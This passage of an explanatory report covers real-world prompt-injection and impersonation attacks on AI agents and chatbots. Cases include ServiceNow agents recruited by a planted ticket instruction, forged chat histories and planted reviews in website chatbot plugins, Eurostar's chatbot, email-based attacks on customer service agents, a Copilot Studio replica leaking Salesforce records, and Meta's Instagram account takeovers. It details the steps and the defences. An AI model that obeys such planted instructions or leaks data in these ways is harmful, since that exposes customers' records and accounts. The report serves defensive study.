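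AppOmni calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but it sells a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and so has a reason to stress their part in the flaw. The two errors behind it, a shared password and an unverified email address, are of a kind much older than language models. Still, the comparison with the older chatbot supports AppOmni's broader point, because the same impersonation that had allowed only one-way phishing now gave the attacker an administrator account.

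To prevent a repeat in integrations that customers build themselves, AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity when ServiceNow links a sender to an account. This requires both changing the setting and having the script that makes the link carry out the check. AppOmni also advises customers to switch off agents they no longer use. ServiceNow's management console flags agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

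### A ticket that recruits other agents

Costello had found another route to confidential records earlier in 2025, and this one required no impersonation. When a ServiceNow agent can't finish a task alone, a coordinating program looks for another suitable agent on its team to help. Three defaults made this possible: both language models that customers could choose supported the search, agents deployed to the same chat automatically joined one team, and each newly published agent was visible to the others.

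In the test AppOmni describes, an ordinary user could create tickets but not read anyone else's. In a new ticket, the user instructed any agent reading it to copy in the text of a second ticket, which the user couldn't open, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this itself. An administrator then used an agent that categorises and summarises tickets. That agent brought in another that could edit records, and the second agent copied the confidential text into the user's ticket, where the user read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give an attacker's account the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

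The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task. ServiceNow calls this setting "dynamic user" and uses it by default. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* also describes an "AI user", a service account with fixed roles, and notes that people can then run an agent with more privileges than their own. An AI user with very few roles might have stopped the ticket attack, but one with many roles would create the same problem as the Jira bot.

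ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were working as intended. It revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the feature stayed on by default, and Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves.

ServiceNow's reply has some merit. The agents found each other because the settings allowed it, and customers could change those settings. AppOmni itself says the attack works only if the agents' tools run without human approval. A setting that forces all of an agent's tools to run without approval was off by default. In the later impersonation attack, the tool that created records requested confirmation, so some customers may have been safe from the ticket attack without changing anything.

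ServiceNow's access rules barred the user from reading the second ticket, but the user read it anyway. A customer who sets such a rule doesn't want ticket authors to be able to bypass it. Slack's 2024 reply about its AI search overlooked the same problem. ServiceNow gives an agent the permissions of the person who starts a task, assuming that this person also decides what the task is, but here the ticket's author decided it.

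ServiceNow has since tightened the design with role masking, which restricts an agent to some of the roles of the person who runs it. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* warns that agents otherwise inherit all of that person's roles, which can increase the risk of privilege escalation and accidental data exposure. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, says role masking is mandatory from version 6.0 of the AI product, although ServiceNow still tells administrators in its documentation to make sure the setting exists. Role masking could keep a ticket agent from handing out the administrator role. It would do less against the copied ticket, because an agent that handles tickets needs permission to read and edit them.

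Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix was to have a person approve the agent's actions, and conceded that this would defeat much of the purpose of automation. Approval would work better here than it did against the impersonation, because the request would reach the real administrator, who might wonder why a summary required copying one ticket into another. But AppOmni also recommends a different remedy, which is to divide agents into small teams by task so that an agent that reads tickets can't call a more powerful one. This limits the damage even if the model follows the planted instruction.

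The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, lists Costello's finding as research into a risk, not as an incident. The index found no outside testing of ServiceNow's agents.

Dividing agents into teams can't protect those that exchange text outside ServiceNow. At the same DEF CON, Utku Yildirim and Ozgun Kultekin presented tests in which one agent read a planted instruction and wrote it into a shared place, such as a Slack channel, where a second agent later read it during its normal work. The agents didn't need a feature for finding each other, only a place where one could write and the other could read. The attack succeeded in 21 of 26 tests, according to AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026). A test counted as a success only if the second agent then used a tool in a way that nobody had intended. The tests ran in a sandbox, and the outcome varied with the model and with what else was in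 its context.

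## Website chatbot plugins: forged chat histories and instructions planted in reviews

A chatbot on a public website answers anyone, while an assistant in Slack or ServiceNow normally answers people who have an account at the company. Many small businesses install their website chatbot as a plugin, a ready-made add-on that connects the site to a language model. In a study released in November 2025, Kaya and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested 17 of these plugins and found two weaknesses. Eight plugins let a visitor rewrite the chatbot's record of their conversation. In fifteen, the software that reads the website for the chatbot also took in text written by strangers, such as customer reviews.

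### Who runs the plugins

Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites. With these, the site's own server calls the model, using an API key that the site owner pays for. The other ten work on any website, and the plugin vendor's server passes messages between the site and the model provider. The vendor manages the API key, gives the owner a dashboard with settings and logs, and charges a regular fee. The owner has less to maintain, but one more company handles the conversation.

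The researchers counted the sites by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the traces each plugin leaves in a page's code. They found 10,417 sites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Most were small, but about 7 percent ranked among the million most popular websites. Some of the sites belonged to local governments, universities and international airports.

These totals include chatbots that don't work. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites in September 2024, only 125 had a working chatbot. Another 37 displayed a chatbot that failed to answer. Thirty of those ran from the site's own server, and many failed because the owner had used up their OpenAI quota. The study also leaves out larger products such as Zendesk and Intercom, which Kaya's team considered less prone to the same mistakes but did not test.

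### A conversation the visitor can rewrite

A language model doesn't retain messages between requests, so the application has to store the earlier ones and resend them each time. Three of the plugins hold a connection open between the browser and the server for the whole chat and keep the conversation with that connection. The other 14 use ordinary web requests, which are independent of each other. Some of these plugins store the conversation on a server or with the model provider. Eight leave it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new question.

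Visitors can change anything their browsers send. Suppose a visitor asks a shop's chatbot for its system prompt and the chatbot refuses. The visitor can edit the browser's next request before it is sent, replacing the refusal with an invented answer in which the chatbot agrees to help. The plugin passes the request on without checking it, and the model receives the invented answer in the assistant role, as its own earlier words. Seven of the eight plugins also let the visitor add messages in the system role, which the model treats as additions to the shop's instructions.

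Forging the chat history is a form of direct prompt injection, and it defeats the training that makes models prioritize system messages over user messages. Kaya and colleagues point out that an attacker can raise a command from a low priority to the highest by changing one token, the role label. The model's training did not cover user commands labeled as system messages.

In August 2024, about 8,000 sites used the eight plugins, and roughly half of those sites used the same one. The researchers tried the attack on 300 randomly chosen sites with that plugin. When they only asked for the system prompt, 1 percent of the chatbots revealed it. When they added a forged message that presented the conversation as a debugging session, 56 percent revealed it if the message had the system role and 55 percent if it had the assistant role. Some chatbots revealed their prompt in only one of the two versions,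 so the researchers obtained prompts from 219 sites in total, or 73 percent.

They had no originals to compare the prompts with. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot, and a model could have made such sentences up. But 76 percent of the prompts closely matched templates that the plugin's maker offers its customers, and 31 percent were exact copies, so most were probably real.

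The match with the templates also means that most of the prompts contained nothing secret. An attacker gains more from using the model for free, for example to write software, than from reading the prompt, because the site owner pays for every answer. The maker of the most popular plugin later added a ban on coding to its templates, which the researchers think was a response to abuse reported by customers. The researchers give no other sign that anyone had exploited these chatbots.

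A website owner would have had trouble noticing the forged messages, because the plugins' dashboards show the chatbot's usual greeting even if the attacker has replaced it, and they leave out system messages. With three of the eight plugins, the owner could have found them, but only in the model provider's log.

Some plugins exposed information without any forgery. Four sent the system prompt to every visitor's browser in plain text. One, used on more than 130 sites, called OpenAI directly from the browser, which exposed the owner's API key for anyone to copy and use. The researchers also found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer service conversations. The owners had apparently included these in the material the chatbot searches, and none of the plugins had a tool for filtering out personal data. This was more serious than a leaked prompt because it exposed other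 people's data, although the researchers report no theft.

About 5 percent of the collected prompts told the chatbot to ask visitors for personal details such as a name or a phone number. The answers go to the model provider, and the plugin vendor can see them too. A small business may not realise that this could violate privacy law.

### What a stricter prompt can stop

The live test covered one plugin and one kind of attack. To compare others, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of a shop chatbot with 35 product pages from the water bottle maker Nalgene. They ran it on 11 models, five from OpenAI and three each from Anthropic and Google, and tried three system prompts based on those they had collected. The basic prompt cast the chatbot as a sales agent, the strict one added a ban on anything outside that role, and the third also explicitly banned coding.

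The attacker tried to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, write a short program, and misuse a tool that posts a notice in the company's Slack when a visitor mentions certain topics. The chatbot's instructions named the Slack channel for these notices, but the attacker tried to make it post in a channel that the whole organisation reads, with a web address in place of the topic. If this worked on a real site, a stranger without a Slack account could post a phishing link where every employee would see it.

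For each goal, the attacker's text reached the model as a forged system message, a forged assistant message or an ordinary typed message. The researchers ran every combination ten times. The table shows the average share of successful attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Role of the attacker's text | Basic prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | System (forged) | 54% | 60% | 60% |
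| | Assistant (forged) | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| | User (typed) | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Write a program | System (forged) | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| | Assistant (forged) | 59% | 38% | 15% |
| | User (typed) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Misuse the Slack tool | System (forged) | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| | Assistant (forged) | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| | User (typed) | 37% | 38% | 37% |

The rows for forged system messages are not directly comparable with the other rows because they cover only OpenAI's models. Anthropic's and Google's models accept just one system message, at the start. In their introduction, the researchers give a range of 25 to 100 percent for unrelated tasks, which fits the forged system messages. Forged assistant messages did less well, at 15 to 59 percent.

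A stricter prompt blocked all typed requests for code, and the explicit ban cut the success rate of forged system messages asking for code from 98 to 24 percent. The stricter prompt also blocked nearly all typed requests for the system prompt, but it did almost nothing to protect the system prompt from a forged message.

With the stricter prompts, typed attempts to misuse the Slack tool succeeded as often as before, and forged ones succeeded more often. The researchers conclude that a prompt can keep a chatbot on its subject without protecting its tools. This is probably because posting notices is part of the chatbot's job, so a ban on other work doesn't cover it. The limits on the tool are in a separate set of instructions, which the attacker pretends to update.

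Results varied widely between models. When the attacker typed the request to misuse the Slack tool directly, Google's three models complied in all 90 runs and OpenAI's five in 2 of 150. Anthropic's smallest model complied every time, while its two larger ones did so in 2 of 60 runs. Yet Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at keeping the system prompt secret when the attacker forged an assistant message. A site owner who chose a model because it resists one attack could therefore be more exposed to another.

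All 11 models are now out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI would remove four of the five OpenAI models from ChatGPT in February 2026, although developers could still use them through the API then. Current models may resist these attacks much better, so the percentages are a poor guide to chatbots that use them. However, owners of small sites don't always update their chatbots. Two of the broken chatbots in the 2024 sample had failed because they relied on a model the provider had deprecated.

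When the researchers began in mid-2024, most website chatbots could only produce text. The most popular plugin added tools in February 2025, and by April, 144 of its chatbots had them. Ten of these could post to Slack, 43 could search the web, and 42 had tools that their owners had built, for example to track an order. The researchers did not test the owners' tools because doing so might have changed something on a real site.

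If a chatbot can use tools, a forged history can be dangerous even if the model resists every instruction in it. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History*, a guide for programmers who build agents with the Strands software kit, explains that a conversation record can include tool calls as well as text. In the Python version of the kit, if the last message in the record is a tool call, the agent runs that tool immediately, without running the model first. Anyone who can write the record can therefore choose which tool runs and what it does. The guide advises developers to build the history only from their own application's records. If they have to accept a history from outside, they should at least remove any tool calls from the end, although forged text and forged tool results would still reach the model.

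### Instructions in a customer review

An attacker who forges a chat history affects only their own conversation, unless the chatbot has a tool that reaches other people. A planted review affects other customers, and the attacker needs only the shop's review form to post it.

Most plugins get a website's content through a scraper, a program that collects the text of its pages and prepares it for retrieval. The scrapers in 15 of the 17 plugins removed the page layout and kept all the visible text, without distinguishing the shop's product descriptions from the reviews below them. Many run again at intervals to keep the chatbot up to date, so they also pick up new reviews. At least one plugin copies the page the visitor is viewing straight into the context. The attacker writes the review once, and the chatbot may retrieve it whenever someone asks about that product.

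Model providers intend retrieved text to have the tool role, which carries the least authority. Only one of the 15 plugins used it, through a search tool made by OpenAI. Seven inserted retrieved text with the authority of the system prompt, four as the assistant's words and three as the user's. In most of the vendor-run plugins, the researchers couldn't see the requests to the model, so they asked the chatbot which role the text had and took the majority of five answers. In their tests, this method gave the right answer whenever the model cooperated, but it is less certain than a log of the requests.

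Owners can't easily spot a planted review either. Only two of the plugins show in their dashboards which text the chatbot retrieved. With the others, an owner who investigates a strange answer sees the customer's question and the chatbot's reply, but not the review that caused it.

To find out how many shops were exposed, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops that had a working chatbot from the most popular plugin. Of these, 41 let customers post reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on their product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular reviews, such as why a customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the review.

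The audit shows that strangers' text had reached 13 of the 100 chatbots, but not that anyone had attacked them, since the researchers planted nothing. The true share may be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. Text from strangers can also arrive through guest articles, social media feeds and support forums. But all 100 shops used the same plugin, and a sample of this size has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

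The researchers tested the attack in their copy of the Nalgene shop. They added a comment praising a bottle and then instructing the chatbot to search the web for Hydro Flask, a competing brand, and show the results. A customer then asked about the bottle. The attack counted as successful only if the chatbot made that search and included the links in its answer.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on where the plugin put the review. With the basic prompt, the attack worked about 40 percent of the time when the software added the retrieved text to the end of the system prompt, as at least three of the plugins do, and 13 percent of the time when the text had the tool role. With the strict prompt, the rates fell to about 35 and 6 percent. Using the tool role therefore protected the chatbot better than using a stricter prompt, and the plugin's maker can make that change for every site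 at once.

The newer and larger models were no better at resisting the instruction planted in the review. When the review was at the end of the system prompt, six of the 11 models never followed it. Four others followed it in at least nine of ten runs, and these included the most advanced models from Anthropic and Google in the test. The researchers think such models are better at obeying whatever is in the system prompt. Progress in following instructions could therefore make this mistake more dangerous, unless providers also teach models to doubt text that a plugin has put in the wrong place.

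Some plugins enclose retrieved text in tags that mark it as data. The tags helped OpenAI's models resist planted instructions but did not consistently help Google's. When the planted instruction arrived in the assistant role, one Google model ignored it in every run without tags but followed it in nine of ten runs with tags.

The planted comment sent customers to a rival but did not extract any data. An attacker could plant a more harmful instruction the same way if the chatbot had access to orders or accounts.

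### Repairs and refusals

Kaya and colleagues told the makers of the eight plugins about history forging in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the most popular plugin stored conversations on the server and had stricter prompt templates. The maker of the second most popular replied that some customers' setups relied on modifying messages, which made it "a delicate balance to address this issue." That plugin now records a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts it. The other six makers had not fixed the flaw when the study came out.

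The fix therefore protected about half of the 8,000 sites, but the seven unrepaired plugins were on roughly 5,700 sites in April 2025, more than in August 2024. Kaya's team identify the plugins only by number, so site owners can't look theirs up, but they can use the browser's developer tools to see whether the browser sends the earlier messages with each new question. If it does, the plugin's maker should be able to explain how the server checks those messages.

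The researchers also warned the makers of the two most popular plugins about instructions planted in reviews, and neither had acted. The response to the simpler leaks was mixed. One maker promptly stopped exposing the system prompt, but the maker of the plugin that exposed API keys only partly fixed the problem, even after a second warning.

The two most popular WordPress plugins each already had more than ten entries in public vulnerability databases for ordinary web flaws. Nobody had reported that the plugins failed to check the conversation, though the flaw had existed for nearly two years. Security testers apparently examined the plugins as web software and gave less thought to what the model would do with a forged message.

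The surest way to prevent forged chat histories is to store the conversation where the visitor can't edit it, either on the plugin's own server or on the model provider's. The study recommends OpenAI's Threads feature for this, but according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, the company shut down the interface that included Threads on 26 August 2026. It was replaced with Conversations, which also stores messages on OpenAI's servers. Either option creates another copy of what customers wrote, and someone has to decide how long to keep it.

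A plugin can also leave the conversation in the browser and sign each message. The server calculates a code from each genuine message and a secret key, and sends the code along with the message. When the message comes back, the server repeats the calculation and compares the codes. A visitor who changes the message can't produce a matching code without the key.

To counter planted reviews, the researchers built UGCBuster, a tool that looks for the parts of a web page containing content from users, so that the owner can keep them away from the chatbot. It groups the page's text by its position in the page's code and asks a language model to look for signs such as usernames and dates. In a trial on 30 pages from ten shops, it found the right sections and wrongly flagged only one, at a cost of about five cents a page. A shop that wants its chatbot to summarise reviews can't exclude them, but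 it can give them the tool role.

The second defence protects tools by having a language model rewrite each tool's instructions with explicit limits, such as that the Slack tool may post only in the channel the owner chose. When the researchers repeated their tests, attacks succeeded 40 to 75 percent less often. However, they used the same attacks as before, and an attacker who knew about the new rules could write a message to get around them. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy raised this concern about both defences. A limit in the plugin's code would be more reliable, because if the software can post in only one Slack channel, no wording will get a message into another.

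### Eurostar checked only the last message

Signing a conversation works only if the server checks all of it. Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and the European mainland, had a more elaborate chatbot than the plugins, with a filter and signatures, but a visitor could still rewrite the chat history. Ross Donald of the British security company Pen Test Partners discovered this in 2025. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* says the discovery began with a researcher planning a train trip. Eurostar had not hired the company, but it had a public programme for reporting flaws.

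Donald first noticed that the chatbot always refused some questions in exactly the same words. According to Cybersecitalia's *Quando si sfrutta un chatbot aziendale per sferrare attacchi cyber*, he concluded that these refusals came from a programmed filter, since a language model would normally vary its wording. The filter checked messages before the model received them and signed those that passed.

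The browser sent the entire conversation with each question, as Hackaday's *Great Trains Not So Great AI Chatbot Security* (2026) also describes. But the server checked the signature on only the latest message. Donald, quoted in Willing's *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (2025), says he ended the conversation with a harmless message, which passed the filter, and edited an earlier message to include his instructions. The model received both and revealed its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

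The system prompt also told the model to write its answers in HTML, the code used to write web pages, so that they could link to help articles. The chat window displayed this code without removing anything dangerous. Donald could therefore make the chatbot return code of his choice, which his browser treated as part of Eurostar's page. This is cross-site scripting, but so far only against himself, because the answer appeared in his own chat.

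To attack someone else, Donald would have needed to get the code into that person's chat, and a fourth flaw might have made that possible. Each conversation had an identification number, but the server accepted any value in its place, even a single digit or an ordinary word. If the server also reopened a stored conversation for anyone who supplied its number, an attacker could have left code there for another customer. Donald did not try this, and nobody outside Eurostar knows whether the server worked that way. Pen Test Partners told City AM that it had not tried to access other people's conversations or personal data.

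Eurostar said that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that all customer data was behind a login. Donald agreed that his prompt injection had not exposed other users' data. City AM's headline, *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, therefore overstates his findings. He showed that an attacker could control the chatbot's answers in the attacker's own browser.

The developer mldangelo, who works on a tool for testing language models, questions in *Eurostar chatbot analysis* whether most of this is a vulnerability. The developer argues that a vulnerability must let an attacker cross a security boundary or do demonstrable harm. Someone who gets past the filter of a public help chatbot can make it talk about other subjects, but any language model will do that. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts of their own, so a leaked prompt isn't necessarily a loss. The developer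 accepts that displaying the model's HTML unchecked was a real bug, though a minor one as long as it affects only the attacker.

This is a fair description of the harm, and Donald said the flaws were not desperately serious. But the filter was meant to control what reached the model, and a visitor could get around it by editing an old message. Donald was more worried about Eurostar later connecting the same chatbot to bookings or loyalty accounts. The tests with the Slack tool support his concern, since forged messages made the models misuse a tool more often than typed ones did. The developer agrees that prompt injection becomes serious once a model can use tools or private data, and recommends the same repairs as Donald, including server-side checks and linking each conversation's number to its user.

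Pen Test Partners emailed Eurostar about the flaws on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June, but received no reply. On 7 July Ken Munro, the company's managing partner, wrote to Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. Eurostar told the company to use the reporting programme, which the company had already done. Eurostar had since moved the programme to an outside provider with a new web form, and had no record of the earlier report. Donald wondered how many other reports had been lost in the move.

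When Munro asked for confirmation that the report had arrived, the head of security replied that some people would consider this blackmail, according to Security.NL. Donald wrote in his published account that blackmail requires a threat and nobody had made one. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged overlooking the original email.

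Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December 2025. Eurostar told City AM that it had promptly dealt with any issues found during early testing. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners had confirmed the fixes before publication, but also quotes Donald as saying the security firm still didn't know how Eurostar had fixed the flaws or whether it had fixed all of them.

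## Customer service agents that send email and look up accounts

Donald worried that Eurostar might one day connect its chatbot to customer accounts. Other companies have already connected theirs. These chatbots, often called customer service agents, can look up an order, change a phone number, pay a refund or send an email. The company first has to check that the person asking is the customer, who may write from any email address or call from any phone. The agent also acts for the company, because its emails come from the company's address and other software carries out its requests.

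Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, which runs programmes that pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws, tested customer service agents and presented the results at DEF CON 34 in August 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) explains the methods and reports more than $50,000 in rewards, earned in a few weekends. Companies evidently took some of the flaws seriously enough to pay for them, but the total doesn't show how common the flaws are. The write-up doesn't give the number of agents tested or the number that failed, and a few large payments could account for most of the money. It reports no theft by criminals.

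### Phishing from the company's own address

Many chat windows can email the customer a transcript. The software copies the whole conversation, including everything the customer typed, into an email and sends it from the company's address. If the software accepts any recipient, an attacker can type a phishing message into the chat and have the transcript sent to someone else. Checking the sender's address won't help the recipient, because the email does come from the company.

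Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say most security teams would treat this alone as a minor problem. But one chatbot also let customers continue the conversation by email. It accepted a message with a forged sender, and a simple prompt then made it send the victim a phishing email from the support address.

The person in the chat may not own the email address they give. The company can solve this by sending transcripts only to an address the customer has confirmed.

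Criminals have abused a similar weakness without any AI. In October 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) received thousands of emails within hours from companies that use Zendesk, including Discord, NordVPN and The Washington Post. Someone had opened support tickets in the site's name, and each ticket triggered an automatic reply with a subject line the attacker chose. Zendesk limits bulk requests, but the attacker spread the tickets over many companies. TechRadar's *A fresh wave of Zendesk spam emails is hitting users* describes further attacks that began in late January 2026.

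Zendesk recommends accepting tickets only from verified users, but some companies prefer to let anyone write in. *Support Ticket #1*, a blog post by another recipient of the spam, suggests that companies confirm each address before opening a ticket. An attacker could still trigger the confirmation emails, but couldn't put a phishing message in them if the wording is fixed.

### Weak proof of identity

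Agents that answer email often identify customers by the sender's address, which anyone can forge. Some of the agents De Ceukelaire tested didn't check the address properly, so an attacker could write as a customer and ask for that customer's billing statements. The reply would normally have gone only to the customer, but the attacker could add a second address to the copy line of the forged email, and the agent would send the reply there too.

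Mail servers can check whether a message comes from a server authorized to send email for the sender's domain, but Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe two ways around this check. The first works because an email can list more than one sender. The mail server checked the first address, which belonged to the attacker, and the agent looked up the account for the last address, the victim's. The agent then sent the victim's data to the attacker.

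The second way uses a genuine email from the victim. The attacker poses as the company's support department and emails a customer who is on holiday, with an instruction to the agent in the subject line. The customer's automatic out-of-office reply repeats the subject and goes to the real support address. The agent receives a valid email from the customer's own mailbox, although the customer never wrote the instruction.

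Both attacks work because the agent treats an email from a customer's address as a request from that customer. An agent can safely answer general questions by email, but the company should require a login before the agent discloses or changes anything in an account. The agent should send replies only to the address stored in the account.

In another test, the attacker used their own email address instead of impersonating someone. They hid the victim's address inside it as a comment, which email addresses may contain and mail systems ignore. The agent's software pasted the whole text into a request to the customer database, which read the comment as a second address and returned the victim's profile. The developers had assumed that an address that works for email is also safe in a database request. They could have avoided the problem by looking up customers by an internal number taken from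 the login.

Some agents email the customer a one-time code, ask for it in the chat, and allow only a few attempts to make guessing impractical. One agent counted attempts separately for each spelling of the email address, so adding a comment to the address gave the attacker three more guesses. This works only if the code stays the same. An attacker could also switch to the company's automated phone line, which may not count the failed attempts from the chat.

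Some phone lines accept a caller whose number matches the one on the account, but callers can fake their number. Others ask for details such as a postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number. Those four digits have only 10,000 combinations, and in one case guessing them was enough to take over an account. The designers assumed that facts about a customer are secret and that a limit in one channel also applies to the others. A company should count failed attempts per account across chat, email and phone, and issue a new code after a few failures.

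### One-time codes in the support mailbox

A support mailbox also receives emails unrelated to customers. If a company registered its social media account with its support address, an agent that handles the mailbox can read the password reset codes for that account.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe a two-step attack, using X as the example. The attacker first emails a company's support address, posing as X, and tells the agent what to do with the next email from that sender. Then the attacker requests a real password reset for the company's X account. When the code arrives, the agent follows the earlier instruction and sends it to the attacker's server inside a web address. The attacker can then log in as the company.

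The mailbox can contain email that isn't a customer request and that the agent shouldn't read or act on. Companies should register their own accounts with an email address whose mailbox the agent can't open. They should also prevent the agent from opening arbitrary web addresses and from following instructions in one sender's email when it handles another's.

An attacker can also use email to get information from other customers' cases. Many support systems give each case a numbered email address, so an attacker can send one message to a hundred consecutive numbers and reach every case in that range, with instructions for the agent to summarise the case and send the summary to an outside address. A company can prevent this by using case addresses that nobody can guess and rejecting emails from people who aren't part of the case.

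A variant of the code theft uses the assistant built into Google's Chrome browser instead of a company's agent. Hidden text in an email made the assistant send the attacker a copy of the victim's reply, which contained a code. The report to Chrome's reward programme ended with the status "Won't Fix".

### The Copilot Studio replica

The security company Zenity had demonstrated a larger leak in 2025, on an agent it built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building tool. Zenity copied the design of the consulting firm McKinsey's customer service agent, which Microsoft had shown in a promotional video in October 2024. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, notes that the replica was connected to a Salesforce test environment, so the attack exposed no real customers' data. The demonstration also doesn't prove that McKinsey's own agent had the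 same weakness.

Zenity Labs' two-part report *AgentFlayer* describes how the replica handled email sent to the customer service inbox. For each email, the agent worked out which customer account it concerned and looked up the employee responsible. It then forwarded the request to that employee with background from Salesforce, where the company kept its customer records. The agent had one tool to read those records and another to send email.

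The attack began with an email to that inbox, which anyone could write to. The email contained instructions to send the names of the agent's knowledge sources to the attacker's address, and the agent did so. A second email got it to list its tools. In the second part of the report, Zenity Labs used the names of the knowledge sources to request the contents of a file listing the employee responsible for each account. The last email contained instructions to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool, and the agent replied with dozens of complete records, as many as fitted into one email. Nobody at the company had to click or approve anything.

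De Ceukelaire's attackers mostly had to impersonate a customer to get that customer's data, but Zenity's attacker didn't need to because the agent could read every customer's records and email them to any address.

Tamir Ishay Sharbat, who carried out the attack, said at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 that agents often have one filter for input and another for output, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools," as SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025) reports. In the replica, the data left through the agent's email tool. The agent's job was to forward requests to colleagues, so a rule in ordinary code that blocked outside recipients would have stopped this leak.

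Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. It didn't explain the fix in detail, but Zenity Labs concluded from tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise and block prompt injections. The original emails no longer worked. Zenity expects attackers to find other wordings and advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. That advice suits an internal agent better than a customer service inbox, which has to accept email from strangers.

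Zenity has a commercial interest in this criticism because it sells a product that checks the tool calls of Copilot Studio agents. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of reports by security researchers but still calls this one sobering. Later findings by other companies support Zenity's doubts about the fix. In December 2025, Tenable (2025) got an AI travel agent built in Copilot Studio to change a price from $1,000 to $0. Claw Times (2026) reports that Capsule Security found another injection flaw in Copilot Studio, through web forms, and that Microsoft's January 2026 patch did not fully stop data from leaking.

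It is less clear how many companies are exposed. *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's summary of its Black Hat talk, reports that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports Zenity's warning that these remain wide open to similar attacks. But the summary doesn't break the number down by what the agents can do, and an agent that only answers questions about opening hours has no customer records to leak.

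### A request to change an email address

Anyone who controls the email address on an account can often use it to reset the password. In spring 2026 attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts this way. The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), which list 20,225 people affected.

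The method required little skill. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes a video in which an attacker, using a connection that appeared to be near the victim's home, told the assistant to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attacker used the code to reset the password. The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House and the US Space Force's senior enlisted leader, where pro-Iranian images appeared.

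Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026) that the AI tool had "functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in separate code that failed to compare the address the person supplied with the one on the account. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, since Meta had let its support bot complete the whole account recovery. The two explanations are compatible, since the attackers didn't need to manipulate the model if no check outside it blocked the request.

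These were real account takeovers. The attackers could have read private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth, though Meta said it didn't know what personal information they had viewed, if any. Meta described its count for Nebraska as an upper limit, because some of the passwords may have been reset by the accounts' rightful owners. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a higher figure from The New York Times of about 34,000 affected accounts, roughly 20,000 of which were compromised. Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent by text message, were safe.

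If a customer asks an online shop's chatbot to change their email address, the model can recognise the request, ask for the new address and explain the next steps. Ordinary code should handle everything else, including the change itself.

The code first determines whose account to change by taking the customer's number from the login. The tool has no field where the model could enter a different number, so even if a customer or a planted instruction gets the model to try to change someone else's address, it can't.

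The code then requires fresh proof of identity. A reply to *Best Practice to Verify User Identity Before Email Update in Auth0*, a question nihalm5930 posted on a login service's forum, warned against relying on an existing login, because the customer may have left the browser unattended or an attacker may have hijacked the session. The Copenhagen Book, a guide for web developers, recommends asking for the password, or for the second factor if the customer has one. The customer should enter either one in a separate form, because a password typed into the chat would go to the model provider and might end up in several logs.

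Next, the code stores the new address separately and sends a confirmation code to it. The old address stays in force until the customer enters the code. This step catches typing errors and proves that the person making the request controls the new mailbox, but it doesn't prove that they own the account, since the Instagram attackers could also receive a code at their own address. The shop's software, not the model, has to compare the codes, count the attempts and decide when a code expires. After the change, the software sends a notice to the old address so that the real owner can object.

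Customers who can't log in are a harder case, and they are the people Meta built its tool for. For them, the code should send a reset link only to an address already on the account. Meta says it will add this check before it relaunches the tool. A customer who has also lost access to that mailbox needs what OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* calls identity proofing, which establishes that people are who they claim to be. The model can explain how to apply for this, but it shouldn't decide whether a customer's story is convincing.

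### A person who approves

Many companies have a person approve an agent's riskier actions, which is known as having a human in the loop. Mitchell reports that after Zenity's demonstration, David Villalon, who runs the AI company Maisa, warned that leaving people out becomes a "catastrophic vulnerability" when security fails. Salesforce has since made human confirmation the default for its agents' email actions, according to Claw Times. An employee who had to approve the replica's last email would probably have asked why dozens of customer records were going to an outside address.

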